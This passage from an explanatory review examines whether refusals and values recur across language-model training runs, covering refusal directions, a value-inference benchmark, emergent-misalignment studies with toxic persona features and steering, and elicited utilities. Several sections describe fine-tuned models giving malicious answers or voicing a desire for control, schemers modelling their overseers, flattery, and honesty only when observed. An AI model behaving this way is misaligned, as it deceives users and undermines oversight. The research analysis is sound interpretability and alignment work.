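Using the same seed made models' refusal rates only slightly more similar. The rates had an average correlation of 0.844 between models from different runs with the same seed, 0.814 between models from runs with different seeds, and 0.985 between models built on a single run. Sharing a seed therefore closed less than a fifth of the gap between models from differently seeded runs and models built on a single run. Two further runs shared only the starting weights or only the data order with an earlier run, and neither made a detectable difference. But these results depend on a handful of pretraining runs, so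 a small effect could have gone undetected.

Repeating the training recipe exactly did not recreate the same network. In other comparisons between seeds, researchers may therefore attribute a difference to the seed when any second run would have produced one nearly as large. Models that share a pretraining run resemble each other because they contain the same trained network.

### Whether skills vary less

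Chang and colleagues also measured capabilities, though not in the same way as refusals. Pretraining runs on the main data collection scored about 58 per cent on average across ten standard tests. The standard deviation between seeds, pooled over all the collections, was 0.58 percentage points. A single model's average refusal rate typically differed from the average for its data collection by 3.44 points.

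That makes refusals look about six times as variable as knowledge scores. However, correcting for the labelling errors would roughly halve the second figure. The group also tested knowledge before post-training and refusals after it, so some of the difference comes from the extra training. The two tests also differ in the number and difficulty of their questions. The comparison is reasonable evidence that overall refusal rates vary more than overall test scores, but it is not a precise measurement.

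The refusal study does not establish that refusals recur less reliably than knowledge, because it measures the two differently. Its result about refusals concerns which requests each model refuses, while its capability scores are averages that don't show which questions each model gets right. Capabilities can also vary in their details from run to run, as they did in the PolyPythias models. Testing whether refusals recur less reliably would require comparing the models' answers to each test question.

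In earlier work on BERT, Chang and colleagues reported that a new pretraining seed changed models' answers to ordinary tasks less than a new fine-tuning seed did, but that it did shift measures of bias. This hints that dispositions depend more on the particular pretraining run than answers to ordinary tasks do, although the two were again measured differently.

Refusal, too, depends on a model's understanding as well as its values. A model may answer a harmful request because it did not recognise the request as harmful, just as an agent may ignore a green line because it cannot detect green. Some of the variation between runs could therefore come from differences in understanding.

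The largest of these models has 1 billion parameters, and nobody has repeated the experiment at the size of current commercial systems. The main obstacle is computing time. Each of the ten runs at 7 billion parameters mentioned earlier took about 15,000 hours on an A100, a graphics chip from 2020. The gap was a little smaller at 1 billion parameters than at 150 million or 300 million, but three sizes from one family of models are too few to extrapolate from.

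### The internal mechanism of refusal

Two runs that refuse different requests might still refuse in the same way internally. Chang and colleagues investigated this in an appendix, using three pretraining runs on the same data with four rounds of safety training each. They started from earlier work that had found a refusal direction in individual models. (Researchers have looked for similar internal directions for values.) Take a network's activity *h* at one layer and one position in the text, and average it over 256 harmful and 256 harmless instructions. The refusal direction is the difference between the averages:

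v = average h (harmful) − average h (harmless)

The projection of a prompt *x* measures how far its activity points along this direction:

projection(x) = h(x) · v / ‖v‖

Such a difference can be calculated in any network, so finding one proves little. The group therefore tested the direction's causal effect and found that it influenced refusals of plainly harmful requests in all twelve models. A mechanism of this general kind seems to recur across the three pretraining runs, even though the models differ in which requests they refuse.

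The appendix then compares the projections prompt by prompt to see whether models from the same run agree more closely than models from different runs. It repeats the comparison across layers and positions, and alongside a separate direction for harm. The harm direction could help distinguish a model that fails to recognise danger from one that recognises it but complies. The researchers also tested whether one run's refusal direction works in another run after a rotation, the same kind of adjustment McCann used to compare features between Pythia models.

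Their most direct test gives one model the projections that a model from another run had on the same prompts, then measures how far its refusals shift towards the other model's. A large shift would suggest that the runs share a way of refusing but differ in what triggers it. If the refusals hardly shifted, most of the difference between the runs would have to lie elsewhere in the network.

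## Does a shared representation of values mean shared values?

All twelve models in the refusal study had an internal direction that influenced refusals, yet models from different pretraining runs refused different requests. Two networks can therefore share part of the mechanism behind a value and still behave differently.

A shared representation of values does not necessarily mean shared values, partly because a model can know about a value without being motivated by it. A con artist understands honesty very well, because he has to imitate it. A language model also needs some representation of honesty to follow the plot of a novel or predict what an honest witness will say. That knowledge is a capability, but whether the model is honest when it could competently lie depends on its values.

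Both sides of the argument about values can expect knowledge of values to recur across training runs, whether or not goodness is a natural abstraction. Even a scheming model would need an accurate idea of what its overseers want. Finding the same representation of honesty in ten networks would therefore do little to settle the argument.

### An experiment that could tell them apart

Suppose a network has to choose between a blunt review of a bad manuscript and a flattering one. It represents how honest each review is, *k*, and how much it will please the writer, *r*, and it picks the review with the higher score:

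score = a·k + r

The blunt review has *k* = 1 and *r* = 0, and the flattering one has *k* = 0 and *r* = 0.5. A network with *a* = 1 picks the blunt review, by 1 to 0.5, while a network with *a* = 0 picks the flattering one, by 0.5 to 0. Both networks represent honesty equally well, and either could identify the more honest review. A probe, a simple classifier trained to read information from a network's activity, would find *k* in both.

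To tell the two apart, researchers would have to change only *k*. If they swapped the two values of *k*, so that each network represented the flattering review as the honest one, only the first network would change its choice. Shared values require a similar *a* in every run, and a probe for *k* does not measure *a*.

A changed choice isn't conclusive either. A network that tells the truth only when someone would notice a lie also has to represent which review is honest, so changing *k* could change its choices. Researchers would have to repeat the test in situations where a lie would go unnoticed.

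### Telling a value from a style

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) tested whether models infer a person's values or only the surface features that accompany them. In their example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain the treatment, and those doctors all happen to be family doctors. An assistant that learned the value would recommend any doctor who explains things well, while one that learned the surface pattern would recommend only family doctors.

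In the benchmark, a model first reads between 5 and 40 examples of one user's choices, in which a value and a style always go together. For instance, the user might always prefer an AI tool that avoids harm and adapts to its users over one that corrects past errors and never changes its behaviour. The test question then swaps the styles, so that one tool avoids harm but never changes, and the other corrects past errors and adapts. The model must predict which tool the user would choose.

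The benchmark covers 11 values, such as justice, loyalty to promises and respect for tradition, and 20 styles that human raters had judged to be shallow preferences. Ashkinaze and colleagues put 12,000 questions to each of nine models from Google, OpenAI and Meta, all released by April 2025. The models followed the value 30 per cent of the time on average, and none reached 50 per cent. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones overall.

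The models could recognise the values when the researchers named them. They predicted the matching option 95 per cent of the time when told which value a user preferred, compared with 91 per cent for people. When given the two values that a pair of options stood for, they correctly matched each option to its value 99 per cent of the time. Ashkinaze's group concludes that the models struggle to infer which value lies behind a pattern of choices. Two further experiments on a smaller set of questions fit this conclusion. Telling the models to go by the user's underlying values raised the rate only to 33 per cent, and having them reason step by step lowered it to 25 per cent, often because their reasoning focused on the style.

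The result resembles Shah's experiments on simplicity bias, in which networks relied on the simplest of several features that worked equally well. It also explains why extra examples made almost no difference. If the value and the style agree in every example, the fortieth example gives no more evidence than the first about which one matters.

That also makes the 30 per cent figure hard to judge. The examples fit both rules equally well, so a model that follows the style has not made a logical error, and some users do care most about whether a tool adapts to them. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that it isn't always reasonable to predict the choice that fits the value. None of their three validation studies with human participants had people do the main task, so there is no human score for comparison.

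More importantly, the models were predicting somebody else's choice. The benchmark therefore measures the ability to infer values, so a con artist would do well on it. A scrupulous model with poor insight into people would do badly, which means a low score doesn't show that a model lacks values of its own. The benchmark also doesn't train the models' weights, and models might learn differently from thousands of examples during fine-tuning.

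On average, two models agreed on 74 per cent of the questions. Some of this agreement follows from their shared leaning towards style. If each model followed the value 30 per cent of the time, independently of the others, two models would still agree 58 per cent of the time. The remaining agreement suggests that the models tended to follow style over the value on the same questions.

### Finding and testing a direction

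Much of the evidence for recurring structure inside models comes from studies of emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write code with security holes, it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code.

Researchers look for the internal cause in two main ways. One is to compute a persona vector, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes. Like the refusal direction, this vector is a difference between two averages, in this case the model's average activity on answers that show a trait minus its average activity on answers that don't. Researchers then test the vector by steering. Adding it to the model's activity while the model writes should strengthen the trait, and subtracting it should weaken it.

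The other way uses a sparse autoencoder (SAE). *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, OpenAI, 2025) applied an SAE with 2.1 million features to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning on bad advice. The researchers took the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, steered the model with each, and kept the ten that most strongly affected misalignment. Adding the top feature to the original GPT-4o produced malicious answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned versions suppressed them. The feature is most active on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the researchers called it the toxic persona. Several of the others respond to sarcasm.

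Steering in both directions is better evidence than a probe because it shows that the feature can change behaviour. But strong enough steering may put a network into a state it would never reach otherwise. The OpenAI group limited this problem by using the strongest steering that kept incoherent answers to at most 10 per cent.

The toxic persona recurred across fine-tunings on bad advice about health, law, car repair and other subjects. The rise in its activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the comparison. However, the same experiments show that a shared representation can be weak evidence of shared values, because the aligned and misaligned models both contain the toxic persona but behave very differently. The well-behaved GPT-4o must already have contained the persona, since steering with it worked before any training on bad advice.

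The feature can even become more active without visibly changing the model's behaviour. When as little as 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data was bad, the feature's activity rose substantially while the misalignment score stayed at zero. Wang and colleagues suggest using this rise as an early warning, which may well work, but it also means that the feature can be active before the model's disposition has changed.

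Something similar seems to hold for good behaviour. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links a model's usual helpful persona to one end of a direction in its activity, and reports that certain prompts and conversations can push the model away from that end. The weights don't change during a conversation, so a network can have a direction for its usual character and still drift out of that character.

### Fine-tunings of one base model

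How much we can learn from recurrence depends on what the compared models already share. They may be fine-tunings of one pretrained network, separate pretraining runs on the same data, or different models that learned from much of the same text. Wang compared features across fine-tunings of GPT-4o, which all inherited the same toxic persona feature, so the recurrence is evidence about which inherited features fine-tuning amplifies.

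A researcher who had found similar features in Llama and Qwen ran a quick, informal check of whether they depended on the fine-tuning seed. He fine-tuned each model three times and listed the 200 features that changed most in each run. All three runs shared 145 features in Llama and 158 in Qwen. Of ten features he had previously linked to misalignment, all ten appeared in every Llama list, but only five appeared in every Qwen list. If an SAE had 10,000 features, three random lists of 200 would usually share none, so chance cannot explain the overlap. But all the runs used the same training data, a set of bad medical advice, so some of the shared features may have more to do with medicine than with malicious behavior.

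Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, compared three versions of one Qwen model, fine-tuned separately on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and extreme sports. The three scored 0.90 on a measure of how far their activity had shifted in a common direction, compared with 0.11 for matched random changes. This is a preprint by one independent researcher about one model, but its interventions are unusually close to the experiment with *k*.

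To find the relevant directions before any harmful fine-tuning, Nadaf had the original model read identical answers twice, once after a prompt that described the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt that described the same speaker as cautious. The words were the same, so any difference in activity had to come from the description of the speaker. Nadaf then tested a small set of directions built from these differences:

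| Intervention | Result with the persona directions | Result with random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Remove them throughout harmful fine-tuning | Misaligned answers fall from 27.7% to 0% | They stay at 27.5% |
| Remove them only after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | Almost no change |
| Add them to the original model | Up to 45.4% of answers are misaligned | None are |

The directions clearly matter, but the second row suggests that a finished model may also express misalignment in other ways, unless the removal was too weak. The first row has a more serious problem, because the model also stopped giving the bad advice it was being trained to give. As Nadaf acknowledges, the intervention may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. That would be a loss of knowledge rather than a change of values, and the experiment doesn't show which occurred.

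Nadaf also tested whether misalignment changes so easily because the loss is flat along some direction, a form of degeneracy. The results count against this explanation. Along the directions tested, the loss rose with the square of the distance, as it does around an ordinary minimum, and curved about seven times as sharply as along random directions. But Nadaf took the tested directions from weight changes that fine-tuning had already made, and did not check whether harmless fine-tuning also tends to move the weights along sharply curved directions.

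Some of the agreement between fine-tunings seems to come from the base model. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on test questions before harmful fine-tuning could predict how well aligned its answers would be afterwards. If the base model largely determines which answers go wrong, ten fine-tunings of it provide much less evidence than ten independent results would.

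Researchers also disagree about how uniform emergent misalignment is. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that changes in eight kinds of bad behaviour lie mostly along one shared dimension. Wang's group found that different training data produced different mixtures of bad behaviour. For example, models trained on insecure code were more likely to mention a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice were more likely to give users harmful advice. Both findings can be true if the changes share a large common component but also differ in smaller ways.

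*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures of emergent misalignment. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but the effect depended largely on the length of the answers in the training data. Nadaf objects that the paper compared the internals of successive saved copies without a chance baseline and without intervening on the model. The objection is fair, but the dependence on answer length is still a reason to be careful in judging what a fine-tuned model has learned.

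### Different models with overlapping data

None of these experiments compares separate pretraining runs of the same design on the same data. The refusal study did, but refusal is only one disposition. The available comparisons of wider sets of values are between models that differ in many ways at once.

In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) examined four open-weight models and found that harmful fine-tuning amplified features related to sarcasm, deception, manipulation and the personas people use to bypass safety training. These features are described in much the same way as those in GPT-4o, but similar descriptions are a loose test of whether the features are the same.

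Vetter's group then searched a million web documents for text connected with the features that influenced misalignment, and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on artificial questions and answers made from the same content did, even across models. One explanation is that a model learns about villains from the documents but learns to reply as a villain from the answers. If so, the form of the content can determine whether it adds to a model's knowledge or changes its values.

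*may research note*, a short report from 2026, compares whole sets of values, using persona vectors for 20 principles that an AI might follow, such as respecting free speech and not claiming to be human. For each model, a 20-by-20 table lists the similarity between every pair of vectors. Comparing these tables, like using CKA, avoids the problem of different internal axes. The tables for OLMo-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B were highly similar. In a map of OLMo's vectors, duties to do good formed one group and duties to avoid harm another, and personal values also seemed to separate from social ones.

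The researchers could not make reliable vectors for a third model, Qwen-2.5-7B, because prompts did not change its behaviour enough. The agreement is therefore between two models that responded well to the method. It is also about how the models relate values to one another, not which values they favour. The researchers make an honesty vector by prompting a model to be honest and then to be dishonest. A model that is honest by default and one that lies by default could have the same vector, and so the same table.

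They also checked how well the vectors predict behaviour. They trained OLMo on one rule at a time, such as not telling white lies, and measured how this affected its adherence to eight other rules. The similarity between vectors correlated at about 0.32 with these side effects. The side effects of training a different model on the same rules were a better predictor, with a correlation of about 0.63. So the side effects of training on a value are partly shared between models, but the vectors capture only part of the pattern.

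### Asking models what they prefer

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) studied the preferences of 23 models by asking them to choose between pairs of possible outcomes. The 500 outcomes included "You receive a pet parrot" and AIs gaining the right to own property. The models had to reply with only "A" or "B". The researchers presented each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

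They then gave each outcome *x* an average utility μ(x), a number for how much the model favours it, and a variance σ²(x), which allows for inconsistent answers. The model prefers *x* to *y* with this probability:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Here Φ(z) is the chance that a draw from a standard normal distribution falls below *z*. If *x* has a utility of 1, *y* has a utility of 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84 per cent of the time.

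These utilities described the choices of larger models better. The largest models preferred *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x* in less than 1 per cent of the cases sampled. More capable models had more similar utilities, even when they came from different families. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that the similarity comes from overlapping pretraining data. That is plausible, but developers also give their models similar post-training, and the comparison cannot separate the two explanations.

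Some of the growing similarity could come from better measurement. Suppose the true preferences of any two models correlate at 0.9. If inconsistent answers limit the reliability of each model's utilities to 0.5, the measured correlation will be 0.45. At a reliability of 0.95, it will be about 0.86. Larger models answer more consistently, so they would look more alike even if their preferences were no closer. Small models may also fail to understand some of the outcomes, in which case part of the convergence would be in the ability to understand them rather than in preferences.

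The forced choice also causes problems. A model without a preference still has to pick a letter. If it always picks "A", combining the two orders makes it look indifferent and hides that it was responding to the position of the options. A consistent answer may only reflect what the model has learned an assistant should say. The answers can also conflict with what a model says elsewhere. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but Mazeika's group notes that it may deny such a preference if asked directly.

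They offer two kinds of evidence that the utilities are more than answers to a questionnaire. First, they trained probes to predict the utilities from a model's internal activity, and the probes worked better on larger models. This is evidence that the models represent something like utility, but, like a probe for *k*, it doesn't show that the representation causes the model's choices.

The second comes closer. The researchers asked open questions, such as which painting a model would save from a fire at a particular museum, and checked whether it named the option with the highest utility. The largest models did so just over 60 per cent of the time. With many paintings to choose from, that is probably well above chance, so the forced choices carry over to open questions to some extent, though naming a painting is still only a statement.
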